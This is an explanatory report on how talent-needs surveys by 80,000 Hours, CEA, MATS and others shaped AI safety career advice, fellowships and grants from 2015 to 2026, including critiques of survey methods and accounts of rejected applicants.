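# How talent-needs surveys shaped AI safety career advice, training programs and grants

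## What are talent-needs surveys, and who acts on them?

In a talent-needs survey, leaders and hiring managers report, through a questionnaire or interviews, which skills or hires their organization or field most lacks. AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, has drawn on such surveys since 2016. The early surveys were broader, covering organizations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources and from which many AI safety organizations came. Career advisers, training programs and grantmakers all use the answers.

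The main career adviser is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers with a large social benefit. As an adviser, it can't create jobs or pay for training, but it can change which careers it lists among its top recommendations (its "priority paths"), which vacancies go on its job board, and what its staff suggest in one-to-one calls. By 2025 its newsletter had more than 500,000 subscribers. It reported in *Fill out this census* that it had passed the results of an earlier questionnaire for job seekers to over 150 organizations and individuals who were hiring or looking for cofounders. It also runs a headhunting team, though it said in an August 2026 job advertisement that roughly half the people hired through its searches had never been in its database.

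Training programs decide whom to admit, what to teach, how long to keep people and which jobs to prepare them for. Researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a selective program of weeks or months that is usually paid and mentored. MATS, a large research fellowship that also interviews employers about their needs, gives its fellows a mentor and a ten-week research phase. But in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS wrote that the relevant skills mostly take years to develop, so the program relies heavily on selecting people who are nearly ready. A survey answer can therefore change whom a fellowship admits much faster than what its fellows know when they leave.

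Grantmakers decide which programs and posts exist. They can pay for a fellowship, a founder, or an extra manager at an organization that has nobody to supervise newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of roughly three years of published material on hiring needs, puts their number at 30 to 60 people worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. One funder's interpretation of a survey can therefore have more effect than the interpretations of many job seekers.

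### How the organizers ask

In August 2016, 16 EA organizations chose from a list of six roles in the survey behind 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). A year later, the list in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 19 skills, and the one in its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) had 23. The options listed influence the results, because an unlisted need appears only if a respondent writes it in.

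From 2017, respondents filled in two columns, one for their own organization and one for EA as a whole. The two columns are different kinds of evidence, because a director knows their own organization's vacancies but is partly guessing about everyone else's.

80,000 Hours also wanted to compare the value of people and money, because many of its readers were choosing between a job at an EA organization and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income. So it asked how large a donation would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. It also asked how much a lack of people or money held each organization back. It called an organization "talent-constrained" if a suitable person would typically contribute more to it by working there than by earning money to donate.

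The donation question puts a monetary value on a person's absence, but an employer who misses one candidate can often hire the next. For the 2024 round, Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, split the question into three: the value of hiring the first-choice applicant over the second, the value of filling a post over leaving it empty, and the value to the movement of gaining such a person at all. Some respondents still found the questions too difficult.

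MATS uses interviews instead. In 2024 its staff talked to people for 30 to 120 minutes each, on condition of anonymity, and wrote a synthesis. 80,000 Hours considered a similar move in 2018, after some of its survey questions were less informative than it had hoped. An interviewer can find out what a manager means by "operations", which covers the work that keeps an organization running, from finance and hiring to events. But readers can't count the answers or check the synthesis against them.

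Terms also change meaning between surveys. On the 80,000 Hours menus, "generalist" meant a generalist researcher. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, a 2026 post, uses the word for program managers, operators, chiefs of staff, founders and field-builders. Field-building is work to enlarge or improve a field by recruiting, training, connecting and funding people. Because these are different jobs, comparing the two sources doesn't show a trend in demand for "generalists".

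Another way to gauge talent needs is to count job postings instead of surveying employers. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs*, did this with three years of listings from the 80,000 Hours job board. A posting is better evidence of demand than a stated wish to hire, because the employer was ready to fill the job. But closed hiring rounds aren't advertised, so Zurek expects senior and leadership roles to be heavily underrepresented.

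### From EA as a whole to AI safety

The 2016 respondents included GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, Charity Science Health and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. The survey did not list AI researchers as an option, so respondents had to write them in. In 2018, 80,000 Hours sorted its respondents by what they worked on: 10 on the long-term future (the category that includes AI), 8 on research into priorities and similar questions, 7 on building the movement, 4 on animal welfare, 2 on poverty and 5 on other things. A vote for "operations" in that survey might have come from an animal charity or an AI lab, so an AI safety program that acted on the total had to assume that AI safety employers wanted the same kinds of staff as the rest of the movement.

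The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours kept the EA-wide format in 2019, when they surveyed invitees to the EA Leaders Forum, an annual meeting of senior staff. In 2023, the organizers of a successor event for people who shape the EA movement, the Meta Coordination Forum, ran a general questionnaire that had 41 respondents, according to *Meta Coordination Forum 2023*. Three CEA staff, Justen, Base and Li, departed from the EA-wide format by also sending a separate survey to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood. They published the results as *AI safety field-building survey* (2023). Of the 19 experts who replied, 11 worked on technical research and 11 on governance, including three who did both.

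After that, most new rounds left out the rest of EA. MATS restricted its early-2024 interviews to technical AI safety. As yams and colleagues explained, the field had grown too large for a few people to follow by intuition. In late 2025 MATS added governance employers, though fewer than technical ones. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported the first survey in this series that 80,000 Hours addressed only to organizations working on advanced AI. However, the 2024 forum round still covered the whole EA movement.

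The main surveys were these:

| When | Organizer | Respondents | Decision it was meant to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | 80,000 Hours | 16 EA organizations | Readers' choice between EA jobs and earning to give |
| Aug 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 38 people, mostly senior staff at 17 EA organizations | The same choice, plus which skills to build and when to donate |
| June 2018 | 80,000 Hours | 37 leaders and managers, mostly at EA organizations | Which career paths 80,000 Hours recommends |
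| July 2019 | CEA and 80,000 Hours | 33 of 56 people surveyed for the EA Leaders Forum | No single decision; CEA offered it as a conversation-starter |
| 2023 | CEA staff, including Justen and colleagues | 41 forum invitees; separately, 19 of 54 AI safety experts | Forum attendees' plans for EA and for AI safety field-building |
| Early 2024 | MATS (yams and colleagues) | 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts | Whom MATS admits and how it trains them |
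| 2024 | Rethink Priorities, with CEA and 80,000 Hours | 25 forum attendees; 7 in a side survey of other EA organizations | Plans and funding for EA's community-building organizations |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours (Barnes) | 38 people running AI safety organizations | Job hunters' next steps |
| Late 2025 | MATS | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | How fellowships prepare people for jobs |

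All these samples are small, and the organizers chose whom to ask. Justen and colleagues told readers to treat their survey averages as the views of AI safety experts whom experienced CEA staff know well, not of the whole field.

The training provider BlueDot ran a smaller survey, talking to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The piece ends by directing readers to BlueDot's free course. Its account of employers could still be accurate, but BlueDot has an interest in finding a need that its course meets.

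### From answer to hire

A survey answer can lead to a hire in five steps: an employer reports a need, an adviser publishes advice about it or a grantmaker funds a program, people train, they apply, and the employer hires some of them. The 2026 post *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes the first part of one such case. It reports that the field had been saying publicly for at least a year that it needed more people, including people from other domains, that organizations launched programs to receive them, and that experienced professionals began to arrive.

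Survey answers can be months old by the time they are published. 80,000 Hours collected its first answers in August 2016 and published them more than six months later, warning that some might be out of date. The June 2018 answers came out that October. The report on the 2024 forum survey appeared on January 29, 2025. MATS was quicker, conducting interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 and publishing its report in May.

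An organization may not be able to act on a survey's findings right away. It can publish an article within days, but a fellowship admits people in cohorts and has to raise money for each one. When MATS published its findings in May 2024, it was seeking donations for a program the following winter.

Training time varies most of all. BlueDot's introductory course takes 30 hours, and a person who already has policy or operations experience may need little more than that to become a plausible applicant. Yams and colleagues estimate that a capable engineer from outside the field can need six months or more before doing useful safety experiments. Someone who has to learn the underlying profession needs years. A student who read the 2018 results that October and spent two years gaining experience would have applied in late 2020, in response to what managers had said in June 2018.

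The surveys are therefore better evidence for redirecting people who already have a skill than for asking people to build one. Redirection can work while the need still exists, but the value of building a skill depends on demand several years later. The 2018 survey question covered "the next 5 years", but the answers were forecasts, often made quickly. 80,000 Hours had noted that demand for web developers faded within a year of its first survey, and the people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how needs would change.

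The last delay occurs at the employer, because each organization has a limited absorption capacity, meaning the number of new people it can hire, supervise and use well in a given period. An organization can therefore sincerely report a shortage while trained applicants wait to be hired there.

Repeating the survey is a poor way to find out whether career advice, training and grants supplied the skills employers lacked. If fewer employers name a skill the second time, they may have hired the people they wanted or changed their plans. The second survey may also have reached different employers. CEA cautioned that some of the change between the 2018 and 2019 results could come from new respondents.

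### How to tell whether a survey shaped a decision

A decision that agrees with an earlier survey was not necessarily influenced by it. This report sorts the evidence of influence into three grades.

Influence is *stated* when the organization that made the decision says that the survey changed or informed it. This is the best evidence available, but it needs careful reading. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that it had reoriented its material over the past year because it agreed with respondents about the movement's main bottleneck. Most of that year came before the respondents had answered, so the survey may have confirmed a course that 80,000 Hours was already on. It printed almost the same sentence in 2018, still with "over the last year". The account by yams and colleagues is more useful because they set out what MATS was already considering before the interviews and then list what it took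 away from them.

A decision is *matching* when it followed the survey and fits the answers in some specific way, but nobody credits the survey. For example, a funder might pay for a residency for operations staff a year after employers named operations as a need, but give other reasons for the grant. A closer fit is stronger evidence that the survey influenced the decision. But the people who make these decisions often answered the survey themselves. Open Philanthropy staff supplied 5 of the 38 respondents in 2017, 4 of 37 in 2018 and 6 of 33 in 2019, and 80,000 Hours supplied three each year. A grant that matches the answers may therefore reflect views that the funder's staff already held and reported in the survey.

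The weakest grade, *timing alone*, means only that the decision came after the survey and is broadly compatible with the answers. For example, a fellowship that doubles its intake the year after a survey may have done so because it received a large donation.

A survey may also have influenced a program that never said so. Zurek found that much of what the field knew about its hiring needs was in unpublished documents or chance conversations between field-builders at conferences. An answer shared that way could change a program's admissions without any statement from the program.

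## How has 80,000 Hours used survey answers in its career advice?

80,000 Hours was steering readers away from earning to give before it ran its own survey. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), by cofounder Benjamin Todd, argued that the EA movement was making a serious mistake by thinking mostly about where to send money. Todd defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would advance it much more than funding equal to the worker's salary. He thought this was true of more causes than the movement realized, so fewer people should earn to give and more should do the work themselves.

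For AI safety, the evidence was that funding was growing faster than the number of researchers. Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it thought would be enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd also knew of other donors, including billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. Higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the skills take many years to learn and few people were interested in the work.

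Todd also used a survey by Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston, who had recently asked 15 leaders of EA organizations what talent they most needed. The recurring answers, as Todd summarized them, included people who knew the policy world, AI safety researchers, managers, operations staff and generalist researchers. All of these came up again in 80,000 Hours' later surveys. To find out whether a cause lacks people or money, Todd's article suggested asking its leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires, which is the question those later surveys became known for. 80,000 Hours was therefore partly using its own surveys to test a view it already held.

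### Putting a price on the last hire

In the 2016 survey, 10 of the 16 organizations wanted generalist researchers, 7 wanted web developers, 7 managers and 6 operations staff. On a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding), their answers averaged 2.1. 80,000 Hours also asked the organizations how large a donation they would value as much as their last hire. The 12 answers had a median of $307,000 and an average of $505,000.

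The question didn't specify whether the donation was a single one or an annual one. In March 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced each figure with a range, dividing by four (the number of years a person in their late twenties typically stays in a job) to get the lower end. The median became $77,000 to $307,000 a year. For many well-paid readers, that range is too wide to settle the choice between taking the job and earning to give. For example, someone able to donate $150,000 a year should take the job if the top of the range is right, but keep donating if the bottom is right.

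Management teams spent an average of 12% of their time on fundraising and 9% on hiring, even though their organizations lacked people more than money. 80,000 Hours noted this mismatch and suggested that suitable candidates might not exist, or that the organizations were putting too little effort into hiring.

80,000 Hours nevertheless used the figures in a career review, *Working at effective altruist organisations*. The review gives the range for the last hire, notes that this is much more than most people could donate, and concludes that a reader who could get such a job, and would fit it as well as other recent hires, should prefer it to earning to give. 80,000 Hours added that it was one of these employers, that employers had a reason to inflate their answers, and that earning to give could still compete for someone donating over $100,000 a year. The survey result is a premise in the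 published argument, so this is *stated* influence, but Todd had already reached the same conclusion in 2015.

The review's other main argument was about replacement. Many readers thought that if they turned down a job at GiveWell, say, someone equally good would take it, so they would contribute little by accepting. 80,000 Hours answered with an invented example. A reader who takes the GiveWell job frees Alice, who would otherwise have had it, to work at CEA. Alice in turn frees Bob to work at Founders Pledge, where the job would otherwise have stayed empty. The movement therefore gains a worker even though GiveWell could have replaced the reader. However, this works only if some employer along the chain has a job that nobody else would fill, so this argument also depends on a real shortage.

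### The 2017 and 2018 results

In the next two surveys, respondents could pick up to six skills for their own organization and six for EA as a whole. In 2017 the most popular choice was good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what's important, with 20 votes in the first column and 21 in the second. 80,000 Hours admitted that this was frustratingly vague, rather like saying "we want really smart people". The 2018 list broke it up into other options. For the main skills that appeared in both years, the results were:

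| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes: own organization / EA as a whole** | | |
| Operations | 10 / 13 | 20 / 21 |
| Management | 15 / 18 | 20 / 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 / 13 | 19 / 14 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 / 23 | 7 / 23 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 9 / 14 | 11 / 19 |
| **Average constraint, from 0 to 4** | | |
| Talent | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Funding | 1.1 | 1.5 |
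| **Median compensation for losing a recent hire for three years** | | |
| Senior | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 |

Votes for policy experts came mostly from the EA-wide column, where AI expertise also did better. Respondents thought the movement needed policy experts, but few wanted to hire them themselves. 80,000 Hours also couldn't tell whether respondents meant people working in government, people working on policy elsewhere, or founders of new policy organizations. Demand for operations staff and managers was much clearer, because in 2018 these skills topped the list of what respondents wanted for their own teams.

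80,000 Hours described the 2018 donation figures as very similar to those from 2017, but the median for a senior hire had tripled, while the average had fallen from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. It's hard to know whether anything had changed, because there were only 24 answers in 2017 and 27 in 2018, and the 2018 answers ranged from $380,000 at the 10th percentile to $20 million at the 90th.

The gap between 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding was easier to interpret, and 80,000 Hours had another reason to believe it. In 2017 it had asked how much more good each organization could do with twice the funding, and with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The average estimates were 36% for funding and 48% for applicants, so doubling the funding would also have helped quite a lot.

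After the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours concluded that many people in these jobs were probably having much more impact than they could by earning to give. It limited this conclusion to people who were an excellent fit, preferably for a senior role at one of the larger organizations, and who wouldn't need much training. It told others who were unsure whether they might fit that there was "huge value" in finding out. In 2018 it repeated this advice and added that most people weren't suited to these jobs.

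### The priority paths

On August 12, 2018, 80,000 Hours published its list of ten priority paths, which included AI policy and strategy, technical AI safety research, work at EA organizations, operations management, and becoming a specialist on China. Quantitative trading was the only form of earning to give on the list, though earning to give was also the fallback for readers with no better option. 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths* told readers who wanted to make their own list to choose a few global problems, identify the main bottlenecks in each, and look for careers that would relieve them.

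80,000 Hours said that the 2018 survey results helped inform its recommendations, but the dates suggest that they mainly supported choices it had already made. The June survey already included a question about the value of several "priority paths". In October 80,000 Hours wrote that the results seemed consistent with its view of those paths, and it didn't mention adding or removing any because of the results. Operations management is the path that most closely matches the answers, and 80,000 Hours had been campaigning for it before the results came out.

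Eighteen people answered the question about priority paths, which asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add a suitable person to the community immediately. The median was $2.5 million for someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.43 million for an AI strategy researcher, and $1 million for a capable person who spoke Chinese well and was about to study public policy in China. These sums depend on what respondents assumed Open Philanthropy would otherwise fund. Some may have imagined it cutting other grants for reducing long-term risks that year, while others may have imagined it giving up a global health grant thirty years later, which they probably valued less. Someone in the second group could name a far higher sum without valuing the new person more.

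80,000 Hours relied on conversations for its detailed advice on AI careers. For a 2015 career review on AI risk research, it talked to leading academics, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and managers at AI companies. Its article *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* draws on interviews with people including three senior US government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers. These people could explain which jobs to aim for and how to get them, details that couldn't be learned from 23 survey votes for "government and policy experts".

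Policy advice was still hard to write from conversations. In its 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours said it might have produced material on AI policy too early, before the people who pioneered that career had settled on how to describe it.

### The retreat from "talent gaps"

Readers soon questioned the donation figures. They asked why organizations that valued a junior employee at several hundred thousand dollars weren't hiring faster, and why they were rejecting people who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours replied on the EA Forum in October 2018 with *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on …*. Its main point was that the survey had asked about current employees, whom the employer had already found, trained and learned to trust. The employer would have to do all of this again for a new hire.

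The staff member who wrote the survey question explained in the comments that it asked about a past hire because leaders could judge a current employee more reliably than they could remember their earlier expectations or predict how the next search would go. The staff member had come to think this was probably a mistake, because the value of a past hire and the expected value of a future one differed much more than most readers realized.

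One commenter thought that the explanation made the case for these jobs even weaker. When an organization makes an offer, most of the work of training the new person and building trust is still ahead. A donor doesn't create that work, which is another reason to earn to give. 80,000 Hours replied that this difference should cancel out if the donation pays for new staff, since the organization then has to hire and train them. But the commenter didn't expect organizations that were already growing as fast as they could manage to spend extra money on hiring. They could use it to raise salaries or make grants to others. The commenter seems right, because 80,000 Hours' reply works only for organizations that would hire more people if they had more money, and those are the ones that lack funding.

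The next month came 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, in which Todd took partial blame for the confusion and corrected nine misconceptions:

1. Fields lack specific skills, not talent in general. AI safety needed machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work, people who could run a small nonprofit or academic institute, researchers who could clarify poorly defined strategy questions, and policy experts with the background for influential government jobs. All of them also had to understand the long-term issues.
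2. A skill shortage is a matter of degree. More donations usually still help a field that mainly needs people.
3. Skill shortages and funding shortages aren't opposites. An organization can have both, or it can have neither and be short of managers or ideas.
4. Different problems have different shortages. Global health needed money much more than work on global catastrophic risks did.
5. The important jobs aren't only at EA organizations. Universities, governments and companies could take far more people.
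6. Placing a high value on recent hires doesn't make hiring the top priority, because a new hiring round brings costs, delays and risks.
7. A shortage doesn't make the job easy to get. Employers typically accept 1–10% of applicants, so one that was three times as keen to hire would still accept only 3–30%.
8. Higher salaries don't always fix a shortage. If an organization with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more, that person effectively costs about twice the old salary.
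9. Shortages can disappear quickly. Some jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

Some of these misconceptions were built into the surveys. The 2016 scale put talent at one end and funding at the other, so respondents couldn't report a shortage of both. The later surveys combined votes from organizations working on different problems, and their results were presented as the needs of the "community" even though mainly EA organizations were invited. Todd's 2015 definition already contained the first correction, because it was about workers with a particular "talent X". But readers could easily overlook that qualification once 80,000 Hours started publishing a single score for how talent-constrained organizations were.

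From then on, 80,000 Hours aimed to name the specific skill bottleneck, the skill whose scarcity most limited progress. It still advised people who could fill one to make that their first priority, and still thought earning to give was rarely their best choice. It advised everyone else to build general career skills or earn to give. This made it clearer who should do what, but the order of preference was the same as before.

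### What 80,000 Hours admitted about the survey

80,000 Hours wrote in its 2018 annual review, reproduced in *Our mistakes*, that it should have been more skeptical about the relevance of the survey results, especially the value of recent hires and the discount rates. It said it had thought too little about how much senior staff time a new hire can take up. It said it would rely less on the figures to justify its positions, but it didn't think its core advice had to change.

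A discount rate here measures how much more a hire is worth now than later. In 2018 the median respondent was indifferent between getting their last good hire when they did and getting two equally able people two years later, which implies a rate of 41% a year. If that were right, spending years preparing for a job would mean losing much of the value of starting now. But a few respondents told 80,000 Hours that they had no use for a second person with the same skills, and others may have thought the same. Such respondents would have accepted only a short delay in exchange for two people, which would have raised the implied rate.

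80,000 Hours cited discount rates in its career advice before it had survey data on them. In December 2017, it wrote that too many engaged readers were going into consulting or software engineering to build flexible skills, when most of them should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. One reason it gave was that discount rates for committed, talented people were high in some paths and seemed to have risen. It first asked leaders about these rates in June 2018.

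By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was recommending that nobody rely on survey figures that valued recent hires in donations when making career decisions. Its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* offers four explanations for the high figures. Respondents may have been wrong, since most seem to have thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. Their recent hires may have been much better than the next candidates. Keeping someone also avoids another search. And some organizations could raise money so easily that an extra donation was worth little to them.

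A small difference between candidates can matter a lot once management time is included. In a made-up example, supervising any new employee costs $100,000 a year. An employee who produces $150,000 of value a year adds $50,000 after that cost, and one who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The first is 36% more productive but worth five times as much to the employer. So a leader could honestly put a huge value on the last hire and almost none on a slightly weaker applicant.

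The strongest objection to the argument against earning to give is that these organizations may have been able to raise money easily. The survey measured the value of staff in donations to the same organization, so an employer with plenty of money might demand millions to give up an assistant because it had no good use for more money. A reader could still do a lot of good by donating to an organization that was short of money, and the survey answers couldn't show how that compared with taking the job.

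80,000 Hours drafted a question for a future survey in which a genie offers one of two things. It can create an applicant who is better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire seemed to be, or it can give a sum of money to whichever people and organizations the respondent thinks will do the most good. The respondent is asked what sum would make them indifferent between the two. This would fix two problems, because the question asks about an applicant instead of a trained employee and the money can go anywhere. However, the question is complicated, and 80,000 Hours hadn't yet tested it on anyone.

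It was reasonable for 80,000 Hours to keep its core advice, because it had reached that advice in 2015 on grounds other than the dollar figures, mainly the arrival of large funders. It had also been right to limit the advice to people who would fit the jobs well. But readers no longer had a number to compare with their own possible donations. 80,000 Hours still concluded from the answers that leaders, when surveyed, believed a recent hire's contribution was very valuable, plausibly worth more than a six-figure donation every year. It had good reasons to suspect that even this belief was inflated.

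After noticing that readers were concentrating too much on EA organizations, 80,000 Hours added many more vacancies to its job board, almost all of them at other organizations. It also used survey answers more modestly, as a check on its own judgment. In early 2020 it asked several highly engaged members of the EA community how much they thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers relative to other work on the long-term future, and found that they overestimated this by a factor of two to five. *Our mistakes* reports that its actual views were reasonably close to the average answer at the 2019 EA Leaders Forum.

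### How good did a machine learning student have to be?

The surveys covered which skills were scarce but not how much of a skill a person needed, which mattered a lot for AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) said that technical researchers should be able to do well in a top-20 master's or doctoral program in computer science or mathematics. 80,000 Hours published a separate review of machine learning doctorates in June 2017, and that year its advisers were talking to readers about becoming safety researchers.

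In early 2018, 80,000 Hours spoke to some key people in AI safety who thought that researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning programs. It settled on the top ten for its career review but remained unsure what to recommend. As a result, some of the people it had advised in 2017 were still following the old standard, and it wasn't confident enough in the new one to suggest that they change their plans. It noted that graduate study in machine learning, which most of them were doing, was also good preparation for AI policy, engineering and earning to give.

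80,000 Hours thought it could have avoided this by finding out what kind of person the work required before advising anyone. A leader survey would have been a poor way to find out. Machine learning and AI expertise received 14 votes as a need of EA as a whole in 2017 and 19 in 2018, but these counts don't show whether respondents wanted many competent engineers or a few exceptional scientists.

Asking employers directly also had a problem, because each one described its own vacancies. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, recommended a machine learning doctorate because DeepMind's safety team was most short of people with that training or equivalent experience. That November, 80,000 Hours published a guide to entering the field through engineering, written with Catherine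 Olsson of Google Brain. Both routes led to jobs, but a student who had heard only about Leike's could have spent years on a degree that an engineering job didn't require.

### The 2025 survey

By the time 80,000 Hours surveyed AI safety employers in 2025, it had narrowed its main focus to helping people work on the transition to AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can (80,000 Hours, 2025). In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that one aim of the new strategy was to identify where the field most needed more work.

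In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Barnes reported that four kinds of people seemed hardest for the 38 respondents to find: excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. These descriptions were much closer to the specific profiles Todd had asked for in 2018 than "management" or "government and policy experts" had been. But the newsletter didn't include vote counts, so readers couldn't tell how many employers wanted each kind of person.

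Barnes also listed the training programs that respondents had recommended more than once, starting with the most mentioned: BlueDot courses, the Talos Fellowship, MATS, the fellowships of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, and the Pivotal Research Fellowship. The order is a poor guide to quality, because a short course open to many people is likely to get more mentions than a selective fellowship, and the programs prepare people for different jobs.

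Several respondents thought that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI to get hired, except in technical AI research. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty, including legal work, contributing to public consultations and building relationships. Respondents also urged job hunters to publish their work, because employers need evidence that an applicant is capable and takes initiative. They recommended startups for learning operations or engineering, and events for meeting employers, especially in Washington.

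Barnes concluded that readers "don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set" to contribute, and that being proactive and willing to learn was often enough. The claim about experience is well supported for policy and other nontechnical jobs, but the claim about niche skills is harder to accept because the same newsletter said employers struggled to find fluent Mandarin speakers and people with the mix of abilities that makes a good chief of staff.

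Other employers set a higher bar. The hiring managers who talked to BlueDot wanted people with a strong track record who could lead work independently from the start. They accepted a few impressive projects in place of years of experience, so they didn't contradict Barnes about the ten years, but willingness to learn wouldn't have been enough for them. MATS found in interviews in late 2025 that organizations were extremely selective because they lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Anyone who concluded from the newsletter that they would probably get a job would be making the seventh mistake on Todd's list.

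### What current career reviews cite

*AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours' current career review of the field, suggests that readers test their fit against standards from individual employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge, and a lot of prior thought about the problem.

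These tests are far more useful to applicants than a vote count, because applicants can try them themselves. Some are several years old, though, and employers may want something different now that AI writes much of their code. The review still uses the ability to get into a top-ten doctoral program, but only as a sign that someone is on track to lead research. Strong software engineers can apply immediately for jobs supporting empirical research, even without a background in machine learning.

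80,000 Hours also updated its *Working in US AI policy* (2019) in 2023, and now refers readers to a November 2025 article for its latest analysis. In *AI policy in the US government*, it tells readers that most federal jobs require US citizenship, and that political and relationship-building skills matter as much as knowledge of the subject.

*Working at effective altruist organisations* still presents the 2016 survey's median donation figures of $77,000 to $307,000 a year as a reason to choose one of these jobs over earning to give. The page includes a 2024 count of Giving What We Can pledges, so someone has edited it fairly recently.

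## Why were good applicants rejected while employers reported shortages?

Some readers who followed the advice to seek a job at an EA organization applied for months without getting one. The best-known case is an applicant who wrote *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym in 2019. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In 12 months they applied for 20 positions, all on the long-term future, EA movement building or related areas such as grantmaking, and received no offers.

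The 20 applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only 4 included any pay. The applicant guessed that counting the time spent searching for vacancies and looking into visas would roughly double the total. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford turned them down after they spent 50 hours applying to its research scholars program. Two other employers turned them down after work trials, with 32 hours spent on each.

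The applicant abandoned three of the 20 applications, one organization decided to hire nobody, and one application was for a research grant, so not all 20 ended in rejection by an employer. But other people sent private messages describing similar experiences, and a commenter reported more than 20 failed applications in seven months. Another commenter did better in the same job market, interviewing with eight organizations in 2018 and getting at least two offers.

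The applicant had believed that EA organizations were "really talent-starved" and that getting hired would be easy. They blamed themselves for this mistake, but they had made it after attending several EA conferences, talking to dozens of people and reading most of 80,000 Hours' advice. They thought work in biosecurity would have been about as valuable as most of the jobs they applied for, but 80,000 Hours had emailed them about EA jobs and never about a biosecurity job. If they had known the odds, they would probably have started looking elsewhere sooner.

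The complaint persisted six years later. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Ball (2025) reported applying for about 25 jobs since January. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, usually 300 to 400, and one at Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200. Such totals exaggerate the competition, because many applications are automated or careless. One reply estimated, without data, that over 800 of the 1,200 applications had no chance. Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, had run five hiring rounds there that each drew between 91 and 137 applicants.

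### Why keen employers still reject most people

80,000 Hours calculated in 2018 that an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would still accept only 3–30% of applicants, compared with a typical 1–10%. If each application has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who applies for 20 jobs has an 82% chance of getting no offers. That chance falls to 54% if the success rate is 3%, 12% if it is 10%, and less than 0.1% if it is 30%. So 20 rejections in a row are unremarkable at the lower rates, even if every employer is unusually keen to hire. In practice the chances aren't independent, since the same gap in a person's experience can count against them every time.

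Ball's vacancies were harder to get than 80,000 Hours' range implies. One hire from 350 applicants is an acceptance rate of about 0.3%, and tripling it gives less than 1%. The calculation also doesn't explain why the acceptance rate was so low. An employer with hundreds of applicants and a real need for staff could presumably hire more of them.

### Scarce skills and crowded junior jobs

80,000 Hours usually answers that employers need particular skills that most applicants, however able, don't have. A commenter on its October 2018 post about slow hiring distinguished senior jobs from junior ones. Organizations working on the long-term future would take almost anyone ready to lead a research group or manage operations for a whole organization, and these people add little to existing managers' workload. Junior researchers need a lot of supervision, and even a manager who did nothing else couldn't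 supervise dozens of them. An employer could therefore sincerely report a shortage while rejecting many good graduates.

The commenter worried about someone like "Alice", an imaginary 23-year-old management consultant. Alice hears that EA jobs do more good than consulting and that employers want capable people. She seems to fit, so she gives up a promising career and keeps applying for EA jobs without getting one.

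One researcher who replied to Ball described the same division from the employer's side. They knew of tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but struggled much more to find anyone who could develop a research strategy and carry it out independently.

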